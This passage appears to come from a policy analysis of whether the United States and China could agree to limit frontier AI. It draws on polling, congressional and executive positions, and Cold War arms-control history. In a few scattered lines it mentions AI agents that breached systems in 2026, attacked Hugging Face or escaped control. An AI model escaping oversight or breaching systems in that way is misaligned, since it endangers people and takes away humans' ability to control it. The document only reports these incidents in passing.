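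Most of the CBS respondents also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Taken literally, their answers mean that they want a slowdown in which the United States stays ahead. A president could claim to deliver that without a treaty, through a voluntary domestic accord and tighter export controls.

Many Americans also think their country is already behind. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. To someone who believes this, a freeze would lock in a Chinese lead. The Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles in 1964 because it would have locked in an American one. Among Republicans, 54 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34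 per cent of Democrats.

### Support for international rules

People who want AI regulated at home may not want a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers calculate how much each feature affected people's choices.

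Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, while making the rules international added about 3 points. Respondents in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to sign any substantive agreement. Across the whole sample, the preference for international rules was stronger when the question was about warfare, which slightly favours starting with military AI.

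An earlier American survey gave a more encouraging result. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. Among those who picked one of the listed arrangements, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a public–private one. But the most common answer was "none of the above", so many people had probably not formed an opinion. In the same survey, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Respondents who worried more about a Chinese lead were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but no more likely to trust a multinational partnership.

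Public opinion in China seems to combine optimism about AI with support for strict rules. In a survey by the Jamestown Foundation (2024), an American think tank, 80 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 91 per cent supported mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in social services. Lundgren and Tallberg found that China was among the countries with the highest support for regulation, but the Chinese preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Respondents may also hesitate to contradict official policy, which favours both AI development and state control of it.

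### Why support rarely decides votes

AI ranked eleventh of sixteen issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published a month before the American midterm elections. Among registered voters, 44 per cent called AI "very important" to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. The 44 per cent figure overstates AI's influence, because respondents could call every issue very important.

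Pollsters get much larger numbers when they ask about AI alone. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. Voters could give that answer without weighing AI against other issues, but in an election the same candidate may disagree with them about taxes or immigration.

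Data centres have had more effect on elections than the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. In an August survey of 1,000 adults described in the Talking Points Memo article, the most common reason for opposing local data centres was environmental damage, given by 28 per cent, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

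Politicians can respond to most of these complaints by refusing building permits or lowering electricity bills, neither of which requires an agreement with Beijing. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction have done little to mobilise the public. The success of the data-centre campaigns fits that argument, but it also suggests that a concrete issue may mobilise people for a different policy than the one AI safety campaigners want.

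A treaty would need support from both American parties. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not strongly polarised advanced democracies. By October, 54 per cent of Democratic voters but only 34 per cent of Republican voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote.

### Experiments with crises and rivals

Few experiments have tested whether a crisis or a rival's lead makes people more willing to cooperate. In GovAI's 2019 research, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans saw different messages about an arms race with China and then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating. The messages mostly had little effect. One that warned about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent but did not produce a comparable rise in support for cooperation.

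*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study posted on the forum LessWrong, asked 42 people how likely various forms of US–China cooperation were. About half first considered an imaginary crisis caused by AI. This group put the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the other group, and the chance of moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project at 20 per cent, compared with 13. The combined difference was just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). But the participants came from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum, and they were predicting what governments would do, not saying what they supported.

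A Chinese lead could also reduce support for limits. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found that a plurality of Americans saw Chinese leadership in AI as a greater danger than rapid development at home. It advised that this threat could "soften support" for restrictions. In 2026, respondents to Change Research's poll accepted the risk of losing the lead, but the two polls' questions differed too much to show that people had changed their minds.

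Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. The preference for international rules was stronger among people who already favoured giving up some sovereignty to solve global problems. If these patterns hold after a real crisis, fear might increase demand for safety rules much more than demand for a treaty.

### Scientists, employees and chief executives

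Prominent scientists were asking for international limits before the breaches. In 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that deadline, the closest governments had come to such an agreement was the unwritten US–China understanding on human control of military decisions. In October 2025 a second statement called for a ban on superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the leaders of the main AI companies did not, according to AiNews' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*.

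The next appeals came from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of AI companies issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten.

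Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* sets out its three steps:

- **Evaluators:** outside experts would work inside every frontier laboratory, with access similar to an employee's.
- **Coordination among democracies:** companies would get a waiver from competition law so that they could agree to limit the rate of progress.
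- **Coordination with China:** governments would attempt up to four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay. Within days, Trump rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. But the United States and China can each veto any binding decision there.

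Expert opinion had probably changed less than the attention it received. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Several researchers had already resigned with warnings like Coxon's. Noahpinion suggests that his reached a larger audience because of the attack on Hugging Face, AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem, or a general sense that the systems had improved.

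In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, added a warning after a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without constraint, and he thinks the industry must depart from its "default path". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the statistician Will Fithian complains that Wang neither promises a slowdown at Meta nor asks for government intervention.

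### Whether the executives are serving themselves

Critics suspect that leading AI companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be* quotes Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller company Cohere, asking whether a few dominant firms should set global safety standards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, says companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. It also points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation expected to exceed $2 trillion, and that describing a product as dangerously powerful may attract investors.

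Sacks's objection overlooks what a company loses by slowing down alone. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that the company's rivals could release better models and take its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Amodei adds that companies that agreed to slow down together could face prosecution for collusion, which is why he wants the waiver. Self-interest also does not easily explain Coxon, who left before his stock options vested.

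A proposal can be sound even if its backers have commercial motives. The Montreal Protocol worked even though DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. A better way to judge a proposal is by which companies its rules would burden. A limit on the largest training runs would burden Anthropic and OpenAI more than Cohere, whereas a licence that required a large legal department would burden Cohere more. Amodei's plan would burden his own company with evaluators and a slower pace, but it would also hold back the company's Chinese competitors through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs.

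### Opinion in Congress

In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on standards for developing, testing and using frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, about four times the number who signed.

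Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Sanders also wants a treaty with China that would do the same. After Wang's essay, Sanders called on the incoming Democratic majority to act, and Ansari demanded an urgent pause.

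Some Republicans share the concern. The scheduled speakers at a September assembly organised by the Future of Life Institute included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). But Republicans and Democrats have agreed more readily on staying ahead of China, as they did at a June hearing described in Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). A senator can hold both views, but they would conflict if a treaty required the United States to give up part of its lead.

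### Chinese experts and officials

Chinese scientists have supported limits on dangerous AI for several years. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In 2023 the participants asked governments to define red lines that would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system" if crossed. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and have published reports on what AI terms mean in each country.

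China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that U.S.–China cooperation on AI governance research intensified even as cooperation between the governments broke down. This research cooperation gives negotiators a shared vocabulary and some personal contacts. There is less evidence that it changes policy in Beijing. The participants cannot commit their government, and they are probably more favourable to cooperation than their colleagues.

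China's official reaction to the American calls for a slowdown was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation, and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei asks China to cooperate while also asking Washington to widen its lead.

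The New Indian Express criticises the essay on the same point, using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up. That outcome disappears when the follower expects a greater loss from catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar argument, though it concedes that public and expert concern does not necessarily change policy. On this reasoning, American companies could help an agreement more by sharing technical records of the 2026 breaches with Chinese scientists than by lobbying for chip controls. However, the records would also show Beijing how capable the agents were.

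## Elections, successions and new leaders

A change of leader can open a policy window without a disaster or a large shift in opinion. New leaders have not spent years defending the old position, so they can drop it without admitting a mistake. For example, Donald Trump's first administration held out for different terms on extending New START, but Joe Biden extended the treaty within two weeks of taking office in 2021, days before it was due to expire. For the same reason, a new leader may abandon a predecessor's commitment.

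### How much new leaders change

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) studied leadership changes around the world from 1918 to 2018. According to Rice University's *New Rice book*, they checked whether alliances, trade, United Nations votes and economic sanctions changed afterwards. They argue that leaders who represent different interests from their predecessors may change foreign policy, but that democratic rules limit how far they can go. In *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, Smith (2016) likewise found that a new leader was most likely to shift a country's voting where rulers depended on a small group of supporters.

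On this evidence, a successor to Xi Jinping might change Chinese policy more than the next president changes American policy. But AI policy has few of the long-standing laws and alliances that keep policy steady in democracies. Trump was able to revoke Biden's AI order on his first day back in office because it was an executive order rather than a law.

A new leader's first year can also be a bad time to negotiate. Leaders who don't know each other may begin with threats and tests of resolve, as Trump and Kim Jong-un did in 2017. Binghamton University calls this pattern a "turnover trap". The Berlin crisis and the end of the nuclear testing moratorium came in John F. Kennedy's first year in office.

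Elections affect negotiations before anyone votes. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* recounts Joslyn Barnhart's argument that Nikita Khrushchev would have pursued détente in 1960, even after the U-2 flight, if Eisenhower had not flaunted American spying in public. Eisenhower's vice-president, Richard Nixon, was then running for president, and Kennedy was accusing both men of letting the country grow weak. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which a hawk may reject a deal that would benefit both countries, because he expects better terms after the election.

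### Why hawks can sell concessions

Nixon had built his career on anti-communism, which protected him from accusations of weakness when he visited China in 1972. Political scientists have since asked whether hawks, who generally favour confrontation, are better placed than doves to make peace. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) used survey experiments to test how the public reacts to each kind of leader and found that hawks have an advantage at home.

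Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain the advantage with a model of arms control. A country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *n*. Each politician's payoff is:

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*)

The first part is what the country has left to consume. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by the value *g* that the politician puts on it. Hawks have a higher *g*. Suppose the United States spends 30 per cent of its resources on its military and its rival spends 20 per cent. With illustrative values of *g*, the formula gives the American spending that each politician would prefer:

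| | Rival stays at 20% | Rival cuts to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove (*g* = 0.8)** | 20% | 18% |
| **Hawk (*g* = 1.25)** | 30% | 25% |

Suppose a treaty would cut American spending to 25 per cent and the rival's to 10. The dove would prefer the treaty to the status quo even if the rival cheated and stayed at 20, so a senator learns little from the dove's support. The hawk would prefer the status quo if the rival cheated, so the hawk's support is evidence that the rival will probably comply, which is useful to a senator who has not seen the intelligence.

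Doves can still get treaties ratified, but they have to make larger concessions. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz compared the first SALT agreements and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on strategic warheads with the second SALT treaty and New START. Richard Nixon and Bush, both Republicans, had little trouble in the Senate. Jimmy Carter nearly secured SALT II in exchange for higher defence spending, but a series of crises made the concessions required too great. Barack Obama promised a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal and won approval of New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Just before that vote, 83 per cent of Americans told Pew that they had heard little or nothing about the treaty, so the bargaining took place mainly among politicians.

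A president who already favoured slowing AI would face the same problem. Senators might demand more money for military AI or tighter chip controls in return for their votes, and those concessions could undo some of the treaty's restraint or drive China away.

A reputation for toughness may help a leader less abroad than at home. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that an adversary may respond less favorably to friendly gestures from a hawk than from a dove. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about a rival than their leaders do, so they look for a signal they can trust. An autocrat does not need to persuade voters, and the officials who could remove him are usually well informed. Goldfien therefore expects the best pairing to be an elected hawk and an unelected dove.

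Goldfien's two cases are the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, pursued peace despite protests and the resignation of several foreign ministers. Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister, persuaded Israelis to give up the Sinai Peninsula, and 75 per cent supported the Camp David accords just before parliament voted on them. Goldfien chose cases that differed in geography, territorial disputes and the balance of power, which makes those factors less likely explanations. But both cases succeeded, so they don't show how often such pairs of leaders fail. An autocratic dove is also protected only from voters, not from violent opponents. Islamist militants in the Egyptian army assassinated Sadat in 1981, although the treaty survived.

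### From Able Archer to the INF Treaty

Fear of nuclear war was intense in 1983. The previous year, an American campaign to freeze both superpowers' arsenals had drawn up to a million people to a rally in New York, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution. In September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. From 7 to 11 November NATO practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared a real attack, and Simon Miles has argued that the war scare is largely a myth.

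On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Ronald Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". On 16 January 1984 he gave a speech that stressed the common interest of the United States and the Soviet Union in avoiding war. This was a marked change from ten months earlier, when he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

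Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), credits the change largely to the events of that autumn. Other explanations are possible, since Reagan faced an election in 1984 and his secretary of state had been pressing for talks since early 1983. Much of the intelligence about Soviet alarm over Able Archer reached Washington only after the speech.

Reagan's new language did not produce an agreement. In 1981 he had proposed that both sides eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, but Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany. Negotiations resumed in March 1985. By then the Soviet leaders Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko had died in office within 28 months.

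Mikhail Gorbachev took over that month and soon replaced the long-serving foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, with an ally. Goldfien finds little sign that Gorbachev worried about looking weak to the Soviet public. Nixon advised him in July 1986 to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president, and Gorbachev needed little persuading. He later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that Americans trusted him.

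At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's missile-defence programme to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, and the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. The treaty eliminated the two countries' 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors into both countries. Conservative activists compared Reagan with Neville Chamberlain, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

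Gorbachev's accession probably did the most to determine the timing of the INF Treaty. The talks collapsed in 1983, in the same month that alarm about nuclear war peaked. Reagan softened his tone fourteen months before Gorbachev took power but got no missile agreement from Andropov or Chernenko. Gorbachev then accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981, along with the inspections that Khrushchev had refused. Crisis and public opinion mattered more on the American side, where they gave Reagan reasons to want a deal when a willing partner appeared.

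This explanation may give Gorbachev too much personal credit. Any Soviet leader in 1985 would have faced a weak economy and an expensive arms race. ChinaTalk cites the historian Hal Brands on how Reagan's military build-up added to the pressure. The Chernobyl accident also strengthened Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war. But Chernenko faced much the same economy and arms race and did not make the same concessions.

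### How successors undo treaties

American presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but in practice they can withdraw from one without it. When Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end treaties.

George W. Bush had campaigned for missile defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. Russia had not broken the treaty, but Bush argued that the threat now came from terrorists and smaller hostile states. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002, thirty years after Nixon signed it. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another nuclear arms treaty.

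Two US presidents responded differently to the same alleged Russian violation of the INF Treaty. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew that August, ending the treaty. It also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

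Less formal commitments can change even faster. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021 and left again in 2026. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether limits on AI would outlast the president who signed them.

### What Trump and Xi want

American policy turned against international AI rules after January 2025. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration and removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. At the United Nations that September, an American official rejected centralised global governance of AI.

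Trump repeated this position on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He opposed "globalist regulation" and said "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but acknowledged "some bad elements". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes his repeated warning that international governance could hold the United States back against China.

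Trump met Xi for an hour that day, their third meeting of 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". His positions are consistent if he objects mainly to international bodies and prefers deals between leaders. But he also opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, which would also rule out a bilateral cap on training.

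Xi is more favourable to international institutions. At the 2025 APEC summit he promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", as Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports. After the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Neither proposal commits China to limiting its own models, and an organisation based in Shanghai would increase Chinese influence.

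Trump could make an AI treaty acceptable to Republicans, much as Nixon did with the opening to China. Because he has dismissed AI safety as a "hoax", he would be unusually persuasive if he told them that a treaty had become necessary. But Goldfien points out that hawks who are able to make peace often don't want to. Xi's military build-up and pressure on Taiwan also make him unlike Gorbachev. If he is a hawk, Goldfien's theory implies that a rapprochement is unlikely.

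### The calendar and the Senate

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, after the US midterm elections on 3 November. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 from January 2027. Voters were mainly frustrated by high prices, the war in Iran and government corruption, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration* (2026), so the result was not a mandate for an AI treaty.

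The defeat could make Trump more interested in foreign deals, which need less help from Congress than domestic laws do. George Chen, a consultant quoted by the Straits Times, thinks an agreement on farm exports would help Trump politically after Republican losses in agricultural states. Chen also thinks agriculture is much easier to negotiate than AI. Democrats plan to investigate the administration, and Trump has promised to veto their bills, which leaves little goodwill for a joint project.

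The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in the autumn of 2027. Xi has no designated successor and faces no formal term limit, so he may well stay on. The United States elects a president on 7 November 2028, and the Constitution bars Trump from a third term. Campaigning will take up much of the year or so between the congress and the election.

The new Senate makes a treaty easier to approve in theory. The table assumes that every senator votes, that all 56 Democrats vote in favour and that the Senate keeps its 60-vote requirement for ending debate on most bills.

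| Form of agreement | American approval | Republican senators needed | What it could plausibly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 | Any of the limits, including a compute threshold |
| Agreement approved by law | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in both houses | 4 | The same limits, with rules that bind companies |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | 0 | An incident channel, and a duty to notify that uses existing powers |

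In the outgoing Senate, a treaty would have needed 20 Republican votes. The eleven needed in the incoming Senate would still be hard for a Democratic president to win, because Republicans would doubt the president's judgement and gain politically from defeating the treaty. If Trump proposed the treaty, some Democrats might refuse to give him a victory.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without a Senate vote. The 1963 hotline took this form, which would also suit a channel for AI incidents. A president could go somewhat further with existing laws, as Biden did when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. A cap on training would probably need Congress. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or legislation for agreements that limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner", and nobody has tested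 whether a frontier model counts as an armament.

Approval by law needs fewer Republican votes and is also harder for a new president to undo. A new president could leave the agreement but could not repeal the statute, so limits on American companies would stay in force until Congress removed them, though a hostile administration might enforce them weakly. That would give Beijing more assurance than Trump's signature alone, since his successor takes office on 20 January 2029.

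## Whether AI cooperation depends on better US–China relations

The American and Chinese governments held their 2026 AI talks during a thaw in relations. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they extended a truce on tariffs. It is therefore unclear from that year alone whether the AI talks would have gone ahead without the thaw. Some analysts and officials believe that relations have to improve more broadly before the two countries can cooperate on AI. Others think that hostile rivals can still make a narrow deal on AI, or hope that talking about AI will improve relations.

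### The case for each order

In 2021 John Kerry, the American climate envoy, wanted the United States and China to cooperate on climate whatever else divided them. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, replied with a version of the détente argument, saying that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. A government that thinks its rival wants to hold it back will suspect the same motive behind a safety proposal. With AI the suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze would favour whichever country was ahead, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have done.

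Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, reaches a similar conclusion. He told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this complicates any talks.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the US side of the AI talks and defends a narrow deal. In a New York speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" while competition continued. On this view, hostility is a reason to make an agreement, because a government that already expects an attack is more likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks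 an incident channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

The hope that AI talks can improve relations is modest. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire also sees some value in dialogue for building confidence. Officials who exchange reports on minor incidents find out whether the other side tells the truth, which they cannot learn from a summit. In the simple race model, honest reports would raise *q*, each government's confidence in the other's restraint.

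### Smallpox and the two navies

The campaign to eradicate smallpox began without a détente between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1958, months after Sputnik, the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed to the World Health Organization that its members eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union had just ended a boycott of the agency that lasted almost a decade. It later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign that started in 1967. The work continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

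The smallpox eradication campaign required little trust between the superpowers. Soviet vaccine worked whether or not the United States kept its promises, most of the fieldwork took place in third countries, and neither side had to give up a weapon. The Soviet military was developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years. In 1971 an outbreak in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, infected ten people and killed three. A former Soviet general later linked it to a weapons test. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, even though it was helping the WHO find every case in the world. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, with both sides reporting civilian accidents and hiding military ones.

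The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is closer to what Washington and Beijing are trying to build. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other through the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and naval officers did most of the negotiating.

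The agreement prohibits captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, requires them to signal their intentions, and requires each navy to warn of dangerous exercises. It does not limit ships or weapons. The two navies exchange complaints through their attachés and review the record every year. There are no inspectors because each crew can see the other ship's violations.

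Dangerous encounters became less common, and the two fleets mostly kept to the rules when they crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the October 1973 war. The annual reviews continued after détente ended and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Even with the agreement in place and relations much better, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988 in a dispute over rights of passage.

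The United States and the Soviet Union did not need good relations overall to sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the SALT agreements in May 1972. Their leaders only had to want these agreements enough. Supporters of détente can point to the signing at the Moscow summit, but only seventeen days earlier Richard Nixon had announced the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, which Soviet supply ships used. There is little sign that the naval contacts improved the wider relationship, which deteriorated through the later 1970s.

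The United States and China have their own naval safety arrangements, a 1998 consultation agreement and voluntary rules from 2014, but these have worked less well. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have long objected that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast. They could object to an AI channel on similar grounds, because a channel would make racing to develop AI less dangerous for the country in the lead.

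### What the two governments have agreed

Formal US–China government talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published the statement and China's summary of the meeting repeated the position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The statement required little of either side, because neither was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

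The Beijing summit of May 2026 did more for trade than for AI. Its main institutional result was a Board of Trade, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI talks then grew out of the trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for their eighth round of trade negotiations. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, China's Commerce Ministry later announced that they had held the first AI dialogue within the trade mechanism.

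The written announcement of the incident channel and the continuing dialogue came five days later. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to The Straits Times, the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore such a mechanism.

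The only source for the understanding on human control of military AI is Bessent's interview of 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry wrote that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. That statement is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

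KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump told reporters he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". In an NBC interview he acknowledged that they had not discussed definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The two leaders could have put something in writing had they wanted to, since in Shenzhen they adopted a four-point declaration with Vladimir Putin on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

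| Date | Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|---|
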